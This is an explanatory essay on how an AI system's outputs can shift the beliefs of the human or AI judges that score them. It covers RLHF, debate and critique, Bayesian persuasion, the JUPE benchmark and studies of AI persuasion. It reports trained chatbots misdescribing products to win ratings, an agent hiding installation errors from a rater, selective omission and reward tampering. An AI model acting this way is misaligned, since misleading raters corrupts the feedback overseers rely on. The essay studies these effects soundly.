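# When an AI's output changes the beliefs of the judge that scores it

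## How an output can change the beliefs used to score it

Developers train and test many AI systems using scores from a judge, which may be a person or another AI model. Training pushes the system towards outputs that score higher. This works only to the extent that scores reflect the quality of the outputs. But the judge has to read an output before scoring it, and reading it can change what the judge believes about the facts the score depends on. A wrong answer can then score well because the judge has come to believe it.

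A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution but cannot see the specifications. A shopping assistant says that a certain set has it, and the shopper believes this and rates the assistant highly for apparently finding the right television. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a marketplace with ten product categories, including televisions, where the chatbot could see a table of every product's features but the customer could not. After training on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of each conversation, one chatbot described two of three products as meeting an 8K requirement when none of them did.

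The same researchers then tested a chatbot with this kind of training with real people. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and the average rating fell to 2.65. Both ratings were of the same conversation, but people's beliefs about the products had changed.

### The pattern in symbols

Write w for a way the facts might be (say, "this television has 8K resolution") and V(y, w) for how good an output y would be if w were true. Before reading y, the judge holds a belief p, which gives each w a probability. After reading y, the judge holds a belief q. The judge has no direct view of the facts, so the score is the value it expects under the belief it now has:

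S(y) = Σ q(w) · V(y, w), summed over every w.

The true value is V(y, t), where t stands for the actual facts. (Liang and colleagues call an expectation of this sort the human's foresight value.) It helps to have one more quantity, the score the judge would give if it understood what y claimed but kept its old beliefs about the world:

S₀(y) = Σ p(w) · V(y, w).

A belief shift is the change from p to q. It is informative if S(y) is closer to the true value than S₀(y) is, and misleading if S(y) is further away.

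Suppose a recommendation is worth 1 if the television meets the shopper's need and −1 if it does not. The shopper initially gives the set a 30% chance of having 8K, so S₀ is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant's reply raises that estimate to 90%, and the score becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the set has 8K, the true value is 1 and the shift was informative. If it does not, the true value is −1 and the shift was misleading. The reply, the shift and the score are the same in both cases, so neither the judge nor an auditor who studies only the judge can tell them apart. The auditor needs independent evidence about t.

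Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use nearly the same construction for human raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The raters form a belief from their observations and score the behaviour by the return they expect given that belief. Lang, Foote and colleagues count behaviour as misleading if it increases the rater's error in either direction, so making good work look bad also counts. Their definition compares the average errors of whole policies (a policy is the model in training), while the one above applies to a single output. Their analysis leaves out the television case because they assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they set aside systems that simply tell people how things turned out.

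Many of the beliefs that change during reading are harmless. To score an output, a judge has to form beliefs about what it claims, whether it answers the question, and whether each step follows from the last. The problem arises when the output changes the beliefs about the world that the judge uses to score it. The shopper checks the claim "this set has 8K" against a belief about the set that came from the claim itself. The two kinds of belief sometimes overlap. Someone who checks a proof line by line is right to end up believing the theorem, because they could verify the steps that support it. The television reply includes no steps to verify, so the shopper has only the assistant's word.

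A judge whose beliefs never changed would not help either. People ask AI systems questions whose answers they do not know, and an answer that leaves their beliefs unchanged teaches them nothing. A judge who always scored at S₀ would mark down every surprising truth. But the best reason to let an output change one's mind, that the system knows more, is also what makes a misleading output effective. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight of AI, argues that evaluators who think a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

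A shift in beliefs can also be misleading without any false statement. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example. A buyer of information thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises that to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. The seller knows both. Suppose the buyer reads the information and then pays according to how much it seems to have improved the forecast. On the paper's logarithmic measure, the first fact alone scores log(0.4) − log(0.1), about 1.39, while the two together score log(0.2) − log(0.1), about 0.69. These figures assume the event happens. Averaging over both outcomes, using the buyer's belief after reading, gives about 0.31 and 0.04, so the first fact alone still scores higher. The seller therefore does better by leaving out the second fact, which moves the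 buyer from 10 points below the 20% that both facts support to 20 points above it.

### Where the output reaches the judge in four methods

The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps: people rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An output can change a rater's beliefs in the first step, when the rater reads it. The rating reflects those beliefs, and the reward model carries their influence over to outputs that no person will read. Casper and colleagues count misled raters among the fundamental limits of RLHF, meaning that fully solving the problem would require a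 method other than RLHF.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. Every statement is meant to change the judge's beliefs. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska looks right until the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has leaned towards the wrong answer at least once during this exchange. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the opponent can undo a misleading shift before the judge decides.

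Critique is similar to debate but shorter. A critic, which can be a separate model or the same model in a second role, points out flaws in an answer, and the judge scores the answer after reading both. Irving and colleagues place critique between plain judging and full debate, and note that the flaws may themselves be too hard to judge, or have flaws of their own. Both texts can change the judge's beliefs, so a confident but mistaken criticism can shift them just as a confident wrong answer can.

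In constitutional self-evaluation, a model acts as the judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version with two stages. In the first, a model criticises its own response under a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten responses become training data. In the second, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model picks the better of two responses under a principle, a preference model (also called a reward model) learns from those choices, and the policy is trained against the preference model. This stage follows the RLHF recipe but uses AI labels for harmlessness, while keeping human labels for helpfulness. At both stages the judge has the response in its prompt, and its beliefs can be read here as the probabilities it then gives to claims. The written principles stay fixed throughout, but they specify what counts as good conduct,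 not which factual claims are true.

### Sycophancy and tampering are different problems

Sycophancy also earns high ratings for bad answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines it as producing answers that fit what the user already believes, often at the cost of truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) formally requires that the user first express or imply a belief, preference or self-image, and that the response then move towards it at the expense of independent judgement. In the notation above, a sycophantic output fits p, the judge's existing belief, whereas a misleading output replaces it. The shopper had no opinion on whether the television was 8K, so the assistant had no existing belief to agree with.

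*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that sycophancy and changing people's beliefs are separate effects. In an experiment with 616 participants, most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded their own views. When the researchers instructed the model to hold a position, opinions moved towards that position. Almost every conversation was sycophantic in manner, but sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, though it did affect how people experienced the conversation. This null result is weak evidence, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison and because an opinion about feminism is not a factual belief against which a judge could score an answer. Even without this result, a common test for sycophancy can miss outputs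 that change a judge's beliefs. The test inserts a user's opinion into the question and checks whether the answer follows it, so an assistant that misdescribes televisions to every customer in the same way would pass.

In reward tampering, the system interferes with the reward or with whatever records it, for example by editing the file that holds the score, so the record no longer matches the judge's opinion. After a misleading shift in the judge's beliefs, the record still matches the judge's opinion, but the opinion is wrong. Both corrupt the developer's feedback, but inspecting the logs can reveal only the tampering.

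### A rational judge and a selective prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a judge's beliefs can shift in misleading ways even when the judge isn't gullible. In its courtroom example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. A prosecutor wants a conviction every time. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) but must report the outcome fully and honestly. The judge knows exactly which investigation the prosecutor chose, and why.

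With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation settles guilt for certain, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge learns that a defendant is implicated, the probability of guilt is therefore 30/60, exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts. If the investigation implicated more than 3/7 of the innocent, the probability would fall below 0.5 and the judge would acquit every defendant.

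| Investigation | Convictions | Right verdicts | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Outcomes per 100 defendants, worked out from the probabilities in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.*

The judge's accuracy is 70% with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so an audit of accuracy alone would show no change. But the investigation changes the kind of error. Instead of 30 guilty people going free (first row), 30 innocent people go to prison (second row). The same example describes a judge scoring an AI's answers if "guilty" means "the answer is right" and "convict" means "accept the answer". The correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, then falls from 100% to 57% (40 out of 70).

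The prosecutor gains because a verdict is all or nothing. Averaged over every case, the judge's belief in guilt is still 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5), as Bayes' rule requires. If the score were the judge's probability of guilt, no investigation could raise the average score. The cut-off at 0.5 turns the same beliefs into 60 convictions, and a pass-or-fail grade has a similar cut-off.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the example to an AI system that knows many yes-or-no facts and a person who wants to guess each one correctly. The system's goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the facts are independent, the signals that are best for the system leave the person exactly as accurate as they would be with no signal. When the facts are correlated, the person can become more accurate, but never more than 1.5 times as accurate as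 they were at the start. The model is very simple, and it keeps the assumption that the person knows the rule by which the system picks its signals. This assumption protects the judge more than any other, because it ensures that a rational judge never does worse, on average, than by ignoring the output.

A judge without that knowledge loses this protection. Suppose the judge in the courtroom believes that the investigation never implicates an innocent person, but the prosecutor actually runs one that implicates everybody. The judge convicts all 100 defendants, 70 of them innocent, and accuracy drops to 30%. In general, if the investigation implicates more than 3/7 of the innocent defendants, a judge who convicts everyone it implicates is less accurate than one who ignores it.

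Lang and colleagues use an example to show how training can find such a gap. Their agent installs software, and a human rater sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log is silent about a package, either the agent never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater gives too little weight to the second possibility, training favours hiding errors. Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a companion example, the agent fills the log with detail that the rater does not want, because a silent log would have looked like idleness. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would score it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Knowing the exact policy is even harder during training, because the policy changes with every update.

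People also make poor use of the selection rule when they do know it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders look at a pool of up to 50 pieces of evidence and show a receiver at most one or three of them. Receivers knew the size of the pool and rightly became more sceptical as it grew, but they stayed too optimistic throughout. In an earlier experiment, *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers. A computer showed them every number that agreed with their first guess and held back some of those that did not. Everyone had passed a quiz on this rule, yet a substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers on the screen. A one-line reminder about the missing numbers cut that neglect by about half.

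Both experiments used abstract numbers and a pool of known size. A judge in AI training has a harder version of the task, because training keeps whatever scored well out of a very large number of attempts. The judge doesn't know how many attempts there were or what the rejected ones looked like.

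## Testing whether a judge has been swayed

An auditor cannot observe a judge's beliefs directly, so the basic test relies on its verdicts. The auditor shows the judge the same answer twice, once alone and once with an explanation, and compares the two verdicts. The auditor has to know beforehand which answers are right to tell whether a change in verdict means the explanation informed the judge or misled it.

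*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents JUPE, a benchmark that runs a test of this kind on 14 multimodal judges (AI models that read images as well as text). The same steps would work for a text-only judge or a person.

### Building the comparison

The auditor first fixes the question and the answer, and varies only the explanation. In ordinary use, well-explained answers are often better, so comparing them with unexplained answers would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the answer's quality. One JUPE item, for example, keeps the same chart of GDP per capita for several countries, the same question (which country finished second lowest) and the same proposed answer (Ethiopia).

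Next, the auditor shows the judge the answer without the explanation. This baseline lets the auditor separate the errors that the explanation caused from those the judge would have made anyway. The baseline verdict only approximates S₀, the score a judge would give if it kept its old beliefs, because the answer alone is also a claim and may change what the judge believes.

The test set needs both right and wrong answers. If a judge accepts more wrong answers after reading explanations, it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have become more willing to accept any answer. Checking its verdicts on right answers is the only way to tell which happened.

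An explanation also makes the prompt longer and makes it look carefully done, and either of these could affect a judge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. JUPE therefore includes two control texts. The first is a generic text that mentions "spatial arrangement" and "salient features" but names no country and gives no reason for any answer. If it moved verdicts as much as a real explanation, the effect would come from the mere presence of an explanation. The second is a real explanation taken from a different question in the same subject area. For the GDP chart, it describes Tajikistan's share of disease burden. It has the style and vocabulary of a real explanation but does not support the answer.

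Everything else in the judge's prompt has to stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt contained example verdicts. When these leaned towards acceptance, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of answers on two datasets, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. An equal lean towards rejection had almost no effect. An auditor who changed the examples between conditions could easily mistake their effect for that of an explanation.

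Some judges also change their verdicts when the prompt stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put every item to five AI judges three times, and one judge gave inconsistent decisions on 16.8% of identical prompts. Repeating each condition shows how many changed verdicts are noise.

### Separating skill from leniency

Two rates summarise the verdicts. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has a CRR of 100% and an IRR of 0%. A judge that rejects answers at random has the same CRR and IRR.

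Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, turns these rates into separate measures of skill and leniency. It treats the judge's impression of how right each answer looks as a number. Right answers get higher numbers on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts any answer whose number is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the judge accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The judge can accept more right answers while also rejecting more wrong ones only if the two groups overlap less.

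Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them. In terms of the two rejection rates:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge leans towards acceptance if c is negative and towards rejection if c is positive. Some studies, including Chen and colleagues', count rejection as the "yes" response, which reverses the sign of c.

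If a judge rejects all of the wrong answers or none of them, z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe this problem in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers before computing each rate, so a judge that rejects all 96 wrong answers gets a CRR of 96.5/97, or 99.5%.

The other problem is that d' is independent of leniency only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. Checking this requires graded verdicts rather than accept-or-reject ones, because each step on a graded scale acts as a separate cut-off. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this check to language models. Small changes in d' mean little in any case, since manipulations meant to change only a model's leaning in *Represented but misread* (2026) also changed d' by 0.14 on average, in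 no consistent direction.

### What explanations did to 14 judges

JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of them, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 are easy questions that Cai and colleagues paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges came from five model families. Each judge saw the image, the question, the proposed answer and any explanation, but no reference answer. It then chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the lower two as rejections.

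GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the supportive explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. Some were the reasoning it produced along with its answer. Others were plain justifications of a given answer. For a third kind, deliberate persuasion, it was told to use one of 41 techniques to make a reader more likely to accept the answer.

| Text shown with the answer | CRR | IRR | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
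| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

*Averages over 14 judges on the 180 main questions, from Cai and colleagues.*

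With supportive explanations, judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They also rejected right answers less often, by 10.7 to 11.6 points, and many of the changed verdicts were therefore improvements.

The averages in the table are enough to calculate c and d' by hand. With no explanation, z(0.424) is −0.192 and z(0.233) is −0.729. Half their sum gives c = −0.46, and their difference gives d' = 0.54. With a plain justification, z(0.297) is −0.533 and z(0.126) is −1.146, so c = −0.84 and d' = 0.61. The changes are −0.38 and about +0.08. These differ slightly from the table because Cai and colleagues calculated c and d' for each judge and then averaged.

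On average, the judges became much more lenient but stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for greater leniency is strong, because the criterion moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. The evidence on skill is less precise, because the 95% interval for the change in d' with a plain justification runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide compared with the starting value of 0.54.

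A fall in c has two possible causes. The judge may require less evidence before accepting an answer, which is how Cai and colleagues describe the effect. Or it may treat the explanation as evidence, and become more confident in right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Raising every impression has exactly the same effect on CRR and IRR as lowering the cut-off, so the formulas cannot separate the two causes. The controls point towards a change in belief, because text swayed the judges when it supported the particular answer they were scoring. Generic text, which gives no reason to believe the answer, moved the criterion slightly towards rejection. Explanations of other questions moved all 14 judges towards rejection, most of them strongly.

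Supportive explanations changed even verdicts that the judges had seemed sure of. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a supportive explanation and 10% when they came with generic text. The 10% roughly shows how often such verdicts change without any real argument.

Deliberate persuasion worked no better on average than a plain justification. Three AI raters scored how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, and across the 41 techniques these scores did not correlate with the fall in CRR. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem, because a plain justification has the same effect.

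The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, rejected 41.7% of wrong answers that came without explanations and 10.4% of those that came with plain ones. The rejection rate fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open models, and by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six proprietary models.

The other two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's CRR rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. Its criterion moved towards rejection by 0.11 or 0.12 with every supportive explanation and with generic text, so the presence of extra text seems to have mattered more than its content. GPT-5.6 Luna's CRR rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and its d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But generic text raised its d' by 0.29, so the content of the explanations cannot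 account for all of the gain.

These results for single judges are based on few answers. Luna's largest gain is about 11 extra rejections out of 96. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, Luna's CRR fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations, a difference of five answers out of 120. An auditor who wants to clear a particular judge needs a larger test than JUPE.

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the effect. The judges were right 93.2% of the time on average when they answered the 70 easy questions themselves. They rejected wrong answers to the same questions 84% of the time when the answers came with no explanation, and 77% of the time when they came with persuasive explanations. The gap between 93% and 84% suggests that an answer can sway a judge even without an explanation, although checking an answer is a different task from producing one.

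These figures may not carry over to other settings, because the main questions were hard for these judges, which rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers even without explanations, and the proprietary models ran with little or no reasoning before their verdicts. The judges did much better on the questions about everyday scenes, with an average CRR of 73.0%, but plain explanations still lowered it to 57.5%. Explanations by a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, had almost the same effect as GPT-5.4 mini's.

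Six of the open models also took the test in other formats. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. Merging the answer and explanation into one response made the effect larger. Ratings of wrong answers rose by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 in the standard format. AI systems usually give the answer and explanation together, so a test that separates them may understate the problem.

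### Why accuracy hid the change

Average accuracy in JUPE fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The drop was small because the judge got worse at rejecting wrong answers but better at accepting right ones. Without explanations, the average judge correctly rejects about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepts about 64 of the 84 right ones, for a total of 105 correct verdicts out of 180. With plain justifications, it rejects about 29 wrong answers and accepts about 73 right ones, for a total of 102. It loses 12 correct verdicts on wrong answers and gains 9 on right ones, but accuracy reflects only the net loss of 3.

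One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate with supportive explanations, even though its CRR fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points. A developer who chose judges by accuracy alone would count this as an improvement.

### Judges can also become too suspicious

Chen and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. In their experiment, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. Five AI judges read customer reviews and then accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied what the assistant said about checking its work, from nothing at all to a claim that it had verified the very requirement that the bad recommendations broke.

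The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account said, so a test that used only bad recommendations would have shown no effect. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of good recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate accounts. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Naming the restaurant in each review greatly reduced these false rejections, but they still rose with more elaborate accounts for three of the five judges.

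The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the opposite results. Chen and colleagues always included a review that exposed the error, and they told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong. JUPE's judges had to check the answer against an image that they often misread. The difference between text and images is probably not the whole explanation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on factual questions and mathematics problems, and found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Stronger judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked good could still mislead them.

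### When leniency is right, and what training changes

A judge that becomes more lenient can also become more accurate. In JUPE, a plain justification made the average judge accept 10.7 percentage points more of the right answers and 12.7 points more of the wrong ones. This change raises accuracy if more than 54% of the answers are right (12.7 divided by the sum of 12.7 and 10.7). If 80% are right, accuracy rises from about 70% to 76%, even though the judge still accepts 12.7 points more of the wrong answers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same effect in judging damage to buildings: when a test contains many badly damaged ones, a lenient criterion can raise accuracy while discriminability stays flat or gets worse.

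So a judge with good reason to think that most answers are right should accept more of them. In JUPE, an explanation was not evidence that an answer was right, because right and wrong answers came with explanations equally often. In ordinary use, right answers may come with coherent explanations more often than wrong ones, and a judge that trusts coherent explanations may then do well on average. To decide whether a shift is harmful, the auditor therefore needs to know what share of answers is right where the judge will be used.

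The harm done by each kind of error matters too. Chen and colleagues take 1,000 recommendations, half good and half bad. With no account from the assistant, the judges miss 7 bad ones and wrongly reject 195 good ones. With a detailed account, they miss none and wrongly reject 300. The detailed account is worth having only if missing a bad recommendation does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

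These calculations assume that the answers stay the same, which is often reasonable when comparing finished systems. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 versions of AI judges and found that those with better scores on a fixed test also ranked agents more similarly to human evaluators, with a correlation of 0.90.

Training makes a fixed test less representative of the outputs a judge will score, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. The share of right answers can change, and the explanations may come to exploit errors that no auditor thought to test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before scoring were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that didn't, but that ranking often reversed once a policy trained against them. A fixed test also doesn't measure how often the policy will produce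 the outputs that a judge gets wrong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a measure of the policy's exposure to each of a judge's errors was a far better guide than fixed-test accuracy to which errors the policy would exploit.

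## How far persuasive text moves people

Most of the evidence on how far persuasive text moves human judges comes from experiments in which a person rates a claim from 0 to 100, reads a message or talks with a chatbot, and then rates the claim again. The effect is the change in points compared with a control group that received no persuasion. Hardly any of these experiments asked people to score an AI's output, so an auditor has to work out what the results imply for scores before using them.

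### Campaigns, chatbots and human experts

Ordinary political campaigning moves people very little. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

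Conversations with AI have larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with AI models. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular stance. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition.

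Some participants read a 200-word message instead. GPT-4o's message moved them 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points more than that. GPT-4.5's message moved them 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.60 points more. The message figures are the better guide to a judge who reads one finished answer. Views about candidates may be harder to shift than views about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

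The effects fade over time. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading matters much less for scoring than for elections, because a judge usually gives the score straight after reading.

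Whether AI persuades better than people depends on when the study was done and on the format. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) combined 121 experiments and found no overall difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) applied stricter criteria, which left seven studies with 17,422 participants, and also found almost no difference (a standardised effect of 0.02). But results varied widely across the seven studies, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the comparisons used single messages.

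The 2026 experiments tested newer models against stronger opponents in live text conversations. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but slowing the AI to human writing speed and cutting its replies from about 294 words to 55 did. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much material it could supply. A judge who reads a long AI answer receives a similar amount.

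### More claims, and less accurate ones

In the UK experiments, each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies or a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Appeals to the person's own moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

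Larger models were also more persuasive, by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Size may matter less for single messages. Bocconi University describes an experiment in which nearly 26,000 Americans read short messages by 24 models, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive.

About 81% of the claims in the UK conversations were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining every persuasive feature would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

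In the 2026 experiments against human experts, people did not notice when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A rater who gives an answer a high score for being informative may therefore be rewarding the number of claims in it.

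### Choosing replies for their effect on belief

One condition in the UK experiments closely resembles training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

Using a reward model to choose between drafts added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3 for open models, an increase of about a third. For the leading commercial models, it added about 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. The commercial models' drafts may be more uniform, which would limit how much selection can help.

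| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

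*Percentage points, from Hackenburg and colleagues. The last row compares with the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction.*

The first row shows that a reward model can find persuasive replies among a dozen drafts, and that those replies were slightly less accurate, though no one had asked for inaccuracy. In RLHF, the reward model instead predicts ratings, which depend on much besides belief change. RLHF also changes the policy itself, whereas the selection here had no effect after the conversation ended. Hackenburg and colleagues think their figure is a lower bound, because the reward model could choose only among replies that followed the same strategy. RLHF training also repeats the selection many times.

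The newer version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one and much less accurate. The two versions differ in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining, and outsiders do not know what changed. Ordinary training may have rewarded persuasive answers, but many other changes could also explain this result.

The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product. A model told to invent evidence made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better, after allowing for the total number of claims. However, a model can usually find true facts for either side of a political issue, and it has fewer to draw on when defending a wrong answer to a factual question.

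### When the question has a right answer

A change in political opinion is hard to call informative or misleading, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Quiz questions do have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on the rest. They knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

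People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, who earned a bonus for success, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

These results can be expressed in the measures that the JUPE benchmark used for AI judges. If the answer under review is the one the persuader argues for, a quiz taker rejects it by choosing the other option. Quiz takers working alone would then reject 70.2% of wrong answers and 29.8% of right ones.

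| Persuader | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Right answers rejected (IRR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Paid human | 62.4% | 22.0% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.1% | 17.6% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

*Calculated from the average accuracies in Liu and colleagues' first study.*

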